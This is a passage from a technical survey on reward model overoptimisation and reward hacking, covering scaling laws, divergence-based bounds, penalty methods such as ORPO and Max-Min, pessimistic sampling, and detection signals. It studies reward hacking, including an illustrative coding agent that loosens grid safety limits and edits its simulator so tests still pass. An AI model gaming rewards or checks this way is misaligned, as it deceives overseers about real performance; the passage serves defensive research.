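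The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain is 1.25 at that point and falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

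Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve its gold reward, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

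Reinforcement learning also diverged far more than best-of-N sampling to achieve the same improvement. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for the other.

Kwa and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the fall in gold reward, neither of which is settled. The first is that error and quality are not independent. Behaviour that the reward model greatly overrates may also have features that people dislike, so selecting for the error lowers quality directly. The second is that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models Kwa and colleagues tested.

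The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Performance again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a loose limit on divergence, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data.

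A model trained in this way has an implied reward, which depends on how much more likely the model is to give an answer than the reference policy is. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of this implied reward on preference pairs had no clear relationship to the quality of the summaries, so a designer could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

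### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model. The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among the relevant responses without information about their rewards.

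The designer has M pairwise comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and limits the average KL divergence from the reference policy to K. With natural logarithms, the average gain in gold reward over the reference policy is at most

σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K limits how much the average reward can rise because moving probability towards rare, very good responses increases the divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K can raise the average by at most σ√(2K), even if the policy is chosen using the exact reward of every response.

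M limits the reward the policy can achieve because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot do better than the best of the relevant responses it has data on. Because rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of that best response grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of such responses.

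When p = 1, the ceiling is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000. Having 500 times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%. Doubling the original ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. With M comparisons, the designer can pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so 300,000 comparisons give a complete ranking of 774 responses. For large M and K, the gain from choosing the best relevant response is within a factor of √2 of the bound. They conclude that the divergence limit should grow roughly with log(pM). A lower limit wastes information in the comparisons, while a higher one risks overoptimisation.

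The theorem limits the gain but does not by itself imply a fall. If the proxy equals the average gold reward given the comparisons, a policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold reward, so raising one also raises the other. The fall in the measured curves must therefore come from reward models that differ from this ideal proxy.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. The largest set had 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. They then used the trained models to choose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

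For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all tested values of N, then fitted straight lines to these peaks against different functions of M. They also tested exponential tilting, which weights each sampled response more heavily the higher its score and approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that each fit explains.

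| Reward model | Labels | Method | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | R² for √M | R² for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results are strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, even when noise changes about a third of the labels. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape over this range of M. The tests clearly favoured √(log M) only for the two larger models with exact labels.

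The fits also test only the shape of the growth, not the size of the ceiling. Choosing from 8,192 responses gives a divergence of about 8.0, which limits the gain to 4.0σ. If p were 1, this limit would be tighter than the data limit for any dataset of more than about 1,500 comparisons, but the measured gains kept growing well beyond that size.

The assumption that rewards are independent also fits the experiment poorly. If it held exactly, labels for one set of responses would be no help in scoring new responses to new prompts, and the trained reward models would have been useless on the 128 test prompts. They worked because they generalised, which the formula represents only through p, a rough measure of how far responses overlap between prompts. The gold scores were not normally distributed either. Aouad and colleagues examined the scores for four prompts, and all four distributions were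 skewed towards low values.

Finding the peak required the gold scores, which a designer would not have. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Capable optimisation in complex environments

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy guided only by the reward model's errors produces responses of average quality, because unfamiliar responses are as good on average as familiar ones. In many environments, however, an arbitrary outcome is much worse than an ordinary one. A robot with random controls falls over and lies still. A highly capable robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange everything around it.

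In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a theory on this difference. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome. An outcome can be an entire future sequence of observations, so the theory also covers reward models learned from human choices. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

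Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot that falls over. The lower one is the true reward from competently maximising a function unrelated to those wishes. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is therefore clearly worse than useless behaviour, though not necessarily the worst possible outcome.

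Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold. Let v be the threshold, let u be the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward there, and let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. The proxy must contain at least

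(1/a) · [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))] bits.

The factor 1/a arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose only one outcome in a million is attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, and that outcome has to be safe in whichever environment the agent encounters. The proxy therefore needs information about roughly a million separate cases.

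With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A pairwise label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons, nearly 8,000 times the size of Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent would need much more information, up to terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Their estimate assumes that safe outcomes are astronomically rare among all possible outcomes.

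One example is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid, with a proxy that counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but the theorem concerns how hard it is to exclude all such strategies in advance.

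The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they are independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. The first rules out generalisation, since learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes within a known group have the same reward, while different groups remain independent. In that version, the factor 1/a depends on the most attainable group.

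In this extension, if the designer could describe one broad group of acceptable outcomes that the agent can nearly always reach, a would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups will generally be as hard to attain as single outcomes, but they assume a deterministic environment in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

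The theorem also assumes that the agent perfectly optimises a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues point out that current systems usually train for a limited time and then run with frozen parameters, so they do not explicitly maximise an outcome-based objective in use. The theory does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy as the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues consider such correction a promising way to reduce the risk without limiting capability.

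They also prove a positive result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". It replaces full optimisation with a policy that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from uninformed behaviour,

where a smaller λ keeps the agent closer to that behaviour. Suppose the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and there is some chance that the best uninformed policies, although equally good in expectation, differ in true value in the actual environment. Then, for any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and a value of λ with which the agent does better than any uninformed policy.

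Optimising a weak proxy gently can therefore be useful, even if optimising it fully would be catastrophic. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right λ without knowing the true reward.

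## Bounds that hold near known behaviour

The previous section's result on weak proxies shows that gentle optimisation can help, but not how gentle it must be. A designer can calculate this from the reward model's average error on a known policy's behaviour and the distance between that policy and the new one. MCVL's 2ε guarantee instead assumes an error bound that already covers the new policy.

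### From an average error to a bound

Write e(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a) for the reward model's error, μ₀ for the occupancy measure of a reference policy π₀, and μ for that of a new policy π. The average error changes by Σ(μ − μ₀)e when the agent switches from π₀ to π. Multiplying and dividing each term by √μ₀ turns this into a sum of products,

Σ [√μ₀ · e] · [(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the square root of the first factors' squares, added up, times the same quantity for the second factors. Therefore

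|average error under π − average error under π₀| ≤ √(ε² · χ²),

where ε² = Σμ₀e² is the mean squared error under the reference policy (in this section, ε is not MCVL's bound on the evaluator), and

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1

is the χ² divergence of the new occupancy measure from the old one.

Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in one corner of a gridworld. The reward model overestimates the reward there by 1 and is exact everywhere else, so ε² is 0.01. The table shows what happens when a new policy visits the corner more often but divides the rest of its time in the same proportions.

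| Time in the corner | χ² divergence | KL divergence | Limit on the added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 24 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The limit is almost exact here. A policy that stays in the corner has an average error of 1, compared with 0.01 for the reference policy.

χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence as a policy moves into states that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy moves entirely into a state with probability p under the reference policy, the KL divergence is ln(1/p) and χ² is 1/p − 1. When p is one in a million, KL is about 14 and χ² is about a million. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, the policy that scored above 1,000 in 1% of cases, instead of one in a billion, had a KL divergence of only about 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. As long as the errors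 have a finite mean square under the reference policy, a limit on χ² also limits the average error, which a limit on KL does not.

If the new policy visits a state that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no information. In Box Moving, the seed data contain no presses of the faulty tile, so MCVL's gate cannot use the bound to score a policy that keeps pressing it. Defences that rely on the bound therefore keep the agent away from such policies instead of scoring them.

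### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy requires only a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, the mean squared difference between them is 2(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 therefore allows a typical error of about 0.45 standard deviations, and it does not limit the error on states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

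One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but a policy optimised for speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

To get a guarantee from r, let g be the gain in average proxy reward per step over the reference policy, and G the gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Apply the inequality above to the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. Under the reference policy, this combination has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Its average under the new policy is g − rG, so g − rG ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

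G ≥ (1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose training has raised the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations.

| Correlation r | χ² | Lower bound on the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.13 |

In the last two cases the theorem does not guarantee any improvement, although the proxy has risen by the same amount. As far as the theorem shows, the policy could be better or worse than the reference policy.

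The bound is positive only if the proxy gain g exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². The largest proxy gain any policy can achieve at a given divergence is √χ², so the policy must achieve at least 44% of that maximum when r = 0.9, and at least 87% when r = 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound can never exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which gets smaller as r falls, despite the factor 1/r. At χ² = 1, this limit is 0.63 for r = 0.9, 0.27 for r = 0.5 and 0.05 for r = 0.1.

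Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective, which is to maximise the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the proxy. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so perfectly optimising this objective can't produce a policy that does worse than the reference. It may not produce a better one either. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards without visiting anything new, yet the bound isn't positive for any policy.

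### Why penalties on actions can fail

RLHF penalises differences between the action probabilities of the new policy and the reference policy, averaged over the states the new policy visits. When the whole response counts as one action, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. The two comparisons differ in tasks with many steps, because small differences in action probabilities can add up to a large difference in which states the agent visits.

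Suppose an agent can fall into a trap and never leave it. At each step outside the trap, the reference policy falls in with a probability of 0.1% and the new policy with a probability of 2%. Inside the trap, both policies act alike. With γ = 0.99, the average KL divergence between their action probabilities is about 0.014, so an action-level penalty for the change is very small. But the new policy spends 66% of its discounted time in the trap, compared with 9% for the reference policy, and the KL divergence between their occupancy measures is about 1.0, roughly 70 times the action-level divergence.

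Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost every penalty on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower bound on the true gain in general.

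Penalising differences in occupancy is harder to implement, because there is no explicit formula for how often a neural-network policy visits each state. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) therefore trains a second network, called the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. When well trained, the discriminator outputs approximately log(μ/μ₀), where μ and μ₀ are the occupancies of the new and reference policies. ORPO subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with this estimated ratio, and alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy.

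They tested it in five environments: the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause, a tomato-watering gridworld, and RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds for each kind of penalty at its best weight. Higher is better.

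| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

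Without a penalty, the policy hacked the proxy in every environment. The action-level penalty prevented this but brought almost no improvement over the reference policy in Pandemic and none in Glucose. In Traffic and Glucose, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap to the policy trained on the true reward, but in Pandemic it closed only 11%. Penalising KL divergence on the states alone did better in Pandemic, scoring −10.24, but still left most of the gap.

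These figures come from the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer could not identify that weight, but the figures show that a good one existed in each environment. The χ² and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, which would make a good one easier to find.

### The cost of poor coverage

The bounds so far give a floor for a particular policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any method could come to a better policy that the designer would like to match, given a reward model with mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses to a prompt. They call the shortfall in true reward the regret. It depends on coverage, which they define as

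C = Σ π*(y)²/π₀(y) = 1 + χ²,

where π* is the better policy and the sum runs over all responses y. C is 1 if the two policies are identical. If π* always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. A high value of C therefore means poor coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any reference policy, any method of choosing responses and any C of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there is a case in which the regret is at least

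¼√(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, that is 0.25, or a quarter of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. More computation cannot reduce it, because the reward model lacks the necessary information.

As an extreme case, suppose the reference policy gives 100 answers with equal probability. One answer has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0, but the reward model scores them all 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.01 because it is wrong about just one answer. The scores don't show which answer is the good one, so whatever policy a method chooses from them, the good answer could be one that the policy gives with probability at most 0.01. The expected reward would then be at most 0.01, and the regret at least 0.99.

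The same framework explains the rise and fall of best-of-N sampling. Ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term rises because choosing from N responses can make any response at most N times as likely as before. The coverage of best-of-N's own output is therefore at most N, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument its average error is at most √(N · ε²). With ε² = 0.01, that limit is 0.4 for N = 16 and 1 for N = 100.

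Even with the ideal N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the best achievable regret by a factor of 1,000, but that of best-of-N by a factor of only 100. The ideal N also differs between prompts, and a designer may have no way to find it. Best-of-N does match the lower bound's dependence on ε if no response is much more likely under π* than under π₀, but this condition is strict. A response with a probability of one in a thousand under π* and one in a million under π₀ is 1,000 times as likely under π*, yet it adds only 1 to C.

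### Pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the number of samples from the degree of caution. It aims to return each response y with probability

π₀(y) · max{(R̂(y) − λ)/β, 0},

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the best policy under a χ² penalty. Responses that score below λ never appear, and above λ the weight of a response grows in proportion to its score. Under a KL penalty, it would grow exponentially.

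The method draws N responses from the reference policy and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then draws a second batch, accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

As an invented example, suppose 90% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary and score 0.5, 9.9% are good and score 0.7, and 0.1% are bad but the reward model wrongly scores them at 1. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.42. The share of good answers rises to 28% and the share of bad ones to 0.6%, however many responses the method draws. Best-of-N would return a bad answer 63% of the time with N = 1,000, and almost always as N grows.

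With β close to √(ε²/C), the regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound. In the example with C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, β would be 0.01. Once N is large enough, drawing more responses cannot push the regret above this limit. Huang and colleagues note that a policy restrained by a KL penalty can fail to meet this guarantee whatever the penalty's weight.

The experiments compared best-of-N with pessimistic sampling across several tasks, language models and reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose above the reference policy's and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score kept rising. With pessimistic sampling, the score levelled off and accuracy did not fall. In several cases, pessimistic sampling's best result was also better than best-of-N's. Performance still depended on the choice of β, and the formula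 for β uses C and ε², which the designer may not know.

### When staying close also blocks improvement

Opryshko and colleagues argue that occupancy penalties are unsuitable when the best policy is very different from the known one, because penalising distance from the known policy also discourages improvements.

In each of their four gridworlds, they tested whether any positive penalty weight λ would rank the Oracle above both the Frozen policy and a hacking policy trained on the observed reward. They scored each policy by its observed return minus λ times its divergence from the Frozen policy, which served as the reference.

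J is observed return and D is divergence from the reference policy, with subscripts O, F and H for the Oracle, Frozen and hacking policies. The Oracle beats the Frozen policy only if λ is below (J_O − J_F)/D_O. If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the Oracle is, the Oracle beats the hacking policy only if λ is above (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O). For example, if the observed returns are 10 for Frozen, 14 for the Oracle and 30 for the hacking policy, and the divergences are 2 for the Oracle and 3 for the hacking policy, then λ would have to be both below 2 and above 16, which is impossible. If the Oracle's divergence were only 0.2, any λ between 5.7 and 20 would work.

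The table gives the percentage of ten seeds in which such a λ existed. Opryshko and colleagues made the policies partly random, either by choosing actions with probabilities that increase with their estimated values ("softmax") or by taking a random action 5% of the time.

| Policy | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
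| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No penalty weight λ worked in Rocks and Diamonds. Absent Supervisor was the only gridworld where a working weight existed for every seed, and this was with softmax policies. Allowing a different λ for each seed made the test easier to pass. MCVL performed nearly as well as the Oracle in all four gridworlds without such a penalty.

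However, the test compares only three policies. Training with a penalty could settle on a fourth that improves on the Frozen policy without hacking but falls short of the Oracle. A figure of 0% therefore means that the penalty cannot favour the Oracle over both alternatives, but it does not imply that the penalty leads to hacking. Results also depend heavily on the choice of reference policy. ORPO did better than training on the true reward in the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, with a reference policy they had designed for the purpose.

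### Optimising for the worst reward that fits

ORPO optimises one proxy and adds a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Its method, Max-Min, aims to maximise the policy's lowest return across these functions.

The worst case has a simple form. Any standardised reward with correlation r equals r times the standardised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes r · g to the true gain. The shift in occupancy has a total size of √χ², of which g lies in the direction of the proxy, so the remainder can do harm only through what is left, √(χ² − g²). The worst-case gain is

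r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For g = 0.8, r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the sharper bound is 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. The two negative bounds also rise slightly, from −0.56 to −0.54 and from −0.13 to −0.12. The sharper bound guarantees larger gains, but it doesn't guarantee a gain for any additional policy, because both bounds are positive exactly when g² > (1 − r²)χ².

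Taking the worst of all such rewards may be too cautious, since many of them would make no sense as descriptions of the task. A second version, Linear Max-Min, assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic, with no negative weights. The designer can also use its worst-case weights to see which features the policy neglects. This version did well when the features were right, but its performance declined when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with features of the true reward that were not used in training. The performance of plain Max-Min hardly changed in that test.

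In practice, ORPO's discriminator trains for too few steps, so it underestimates how unusual some states are, and the policy still visits states that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits.

The table below gives true returns at the settings Liu and colleagues chose. It also lists which of nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, had the Max-Min policy doing better than the reference policy.

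| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-Min | Values of r that beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Max-Min and ORPO performed about equally well on the true reward. In RLHF, both beat the reference policy, scoring 16.3 and 16.5 against its 16.0. Max-Min did better in the worst case. In Pandemic with r = 0.7, its worst-case return was −63, compared with about −292,000 for ORPO at the corresponding penalty weight.

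On this scale, the reference policy scores 0. The worst-case returns of the Max-Min policies were negative at every value of r in all four environments, so the theorem did not guarantee that any of them improved on the reference policy. Training also fell short of its own objective, because the agent could have scored 0 by copying the reference policy. The results at low r also suggest that training fell short. A low r should make the agent more cautious, but in Glucose the policy trained with r = 0.1 had a true return of −169,300, more than twice as negative as the reference policy's. The formula is exact, but the training uses estimated occupancy ratios and an imperfect optimiser.

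### Can a designer measure r and coverage?

The χ² divergence between two known policies does not depend on any reward, so in principle a designer can estimate it without knowing the intended reward. For a language model, the probability of each response is available, and C is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses drawn from the new policy π. However, a few rare responses may account for nearly all of C. If π gives a response a probability of 1% and π₀ gives it one in a billion, that response adds 100,000 to C, but a sample of 50 responses will miss it about 60% of the time.

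For longer tasks, the designer also needs a discriminator. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the error of the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In Pandemic and Glucose, their discriminator found no states outside the reference policy's behaviour, and they could not tell whether there were none or the discriminator had missed them.

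The coverage in Huang and colleagues' lower bound is harder to obtain because it concerns a better policy that the designer has not found. Estimating it requires some knowledge of which responses are good, and therefore some knowledge of the intended reward.

The correlation r is defined in terms of the intended reward. As with MCVL's ε_R, testing the reward model on new observed rewards can therefore establish r only if those rewards are correct on everything the reference policy does, as they are in the Safe versions of MCVL's gridworlds. Liu and colleagues say that choosing r by the best true return, as was done for ORPO, is not feasible in practice. They chose r partly by comparing worst-case returns, which needs no true reward, but this comparison cannot establish whether the true reward has the correlation they assumed. Assuming a higher r also limits the comparison to rewards less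 unfavourable to a policy, so the same policy tends to look safer.

They recommend instead collecting true-reward labels for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating the correlation directly, with a confidence interval. If 100 independent labels give a correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. Using the lower end modestly reduces the guaranteed gain in the first example, from 0.40 to 0.33. The labels cover only ordinary behaviour, so nobody has to produce or recognise a hack to obtain them.

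But the interval assumes independent, roughly normal data, and successive states in a trajectory are not independent. Rare events can also dominate r. A state that the reference policy visits once in 10,000 steps, with a reward 100 standard deviations from the mean, would account for the entire variance of the reward. A sample of 100 labels would miss that state 99% of the time and could give a high correlation for a proxy that is wrong about it.

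## Detecting errors while the agent trains

The bounds in the previous section weaken as training moves the policy away from known behaviour. A designer therefore needs some sign during training that the policy has reached behaviour the reward model scores wrongly. Some signs come from numbers the training run already produces, while others require additional models or trusted labels.

### The gap between observed and predicted reward

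MCVL runs its full check when the observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction by at least δ. Of the signs of an error, this difference takes the least compute to check, requiring one prediction and one subtraction per transition. In Box Moving, it is large for the first press of the faulty tile.

Opryshko and colleagues compared three ways of using this gap in Box Moving. The first forecasted the effect of every transition, whatever its gap. The standard version of MCVL did so only when the gap reached δ, and performed about as well with less computation. The third, the cautious version described earlier, discarded every transition with a large gap and fell short of the best performance. A large gap is therefore useful for choosing which transitions to examine, but is not a good enough reason to reject them.

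If the reward model already predicts the reward from a hack, as it may for the boosts in CoastRunners, there is no gap between predicted and actual reward, so MCVL never runs a full check. Checking every transition would not help much, because the same model would give the hack a high score.

The hacks in the robot tasks were also unusually easy to detect in this way. In HalfCheetah, the faulty sensor adds at least 230 to the reward when it fails, while the threshold δ is 2. A hack that added 1.9 per step would never trigger a check if the reward model were otherwise exact, yet over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 it would add about 190 to the discounted return. The designer can set δ to 0, but MCVL then has to run two forecasts for almost every transition.

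In RLHF, new responses usually have no observed reward, so the reward model's errors can't be detected by comparing its scores with observed rewards.

### Returns that no policy could earn

Sometimes the designer knows the highest return that legitimate behaviour can earn. In Box Moving, the intended reward is at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.95 a 30-step return cannot exceed 15.7. The hacking policy's return of 32.6 is more than twice that, so the agent must be collecting reward from something other than moving the box up.

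The same test also works on predicted returns, where it reveals an error in the evaluator. If the evaluator predicted a 30-step return of 25 for some policy, the prediction would exceed the ceiling by 9.3, so the evaluator would be overrating that policy by at least that much. This excess is a lower limit on MCVL's ε, which is otherwise very hard to measure. Opryshko and colleagues observed an impossible predicted return in the one Ant seed that exploited its frozen reward model, but they did not test this check as an alarm.

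This check misses every hack that stays below the ceiling. In Absent Supervisor, crossing the punishment cell only shortens the route to the goal, so the return looks like that of a slightly better honest policy. The ceiling may also be unknown. For example, the top speed of a simulated cheetah is hard to calculate, and a guess that is too high lets more hacks through.

A competent policy's score can serve as a rough substitute. In the three robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, policies trained on a learned reward scored between 1.6 and 13 times as high on that reward as policies trained on the true one. But a real improvement could also raise the score, so a high score is a reason to inspect the policy and does not prove a hack.

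The check also depends on the type of score. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so they have no natural ceiling. If a judge outputs a probability, its score cannot exceed 1, no matter how large its error is.

### Disagreement between reward models

When there is no observed reward, a designer can compare the predictions of an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task. The models tend to agree on inputs like their training data, because the data determine the answer there. On unfamiliar inputs, their predictions depend more on random details of training, so they often differ. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study of such ensembles, describes reward models as underspecified, meaning that models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards on unfamiliar data.

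The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but one very high score can then outweigh several accurate ones. Two more cautious rules are to take the lowest score or to subtract a penalty for disagreement,

mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The following scores are invented.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
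|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and scored correctly | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Poor, overrated by all five | 4.8, 4.7, 4.9, 4.8, 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Averaging ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good one. Both cautious rules correct this, but no rule corrects the last case.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setting modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses in place of human raters. The researchers trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on these labels and used the ensembles to guide a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among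 raters.

In tests of best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles achieved a higher final gold reward than the average single reward model. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules for combining the models' scores showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

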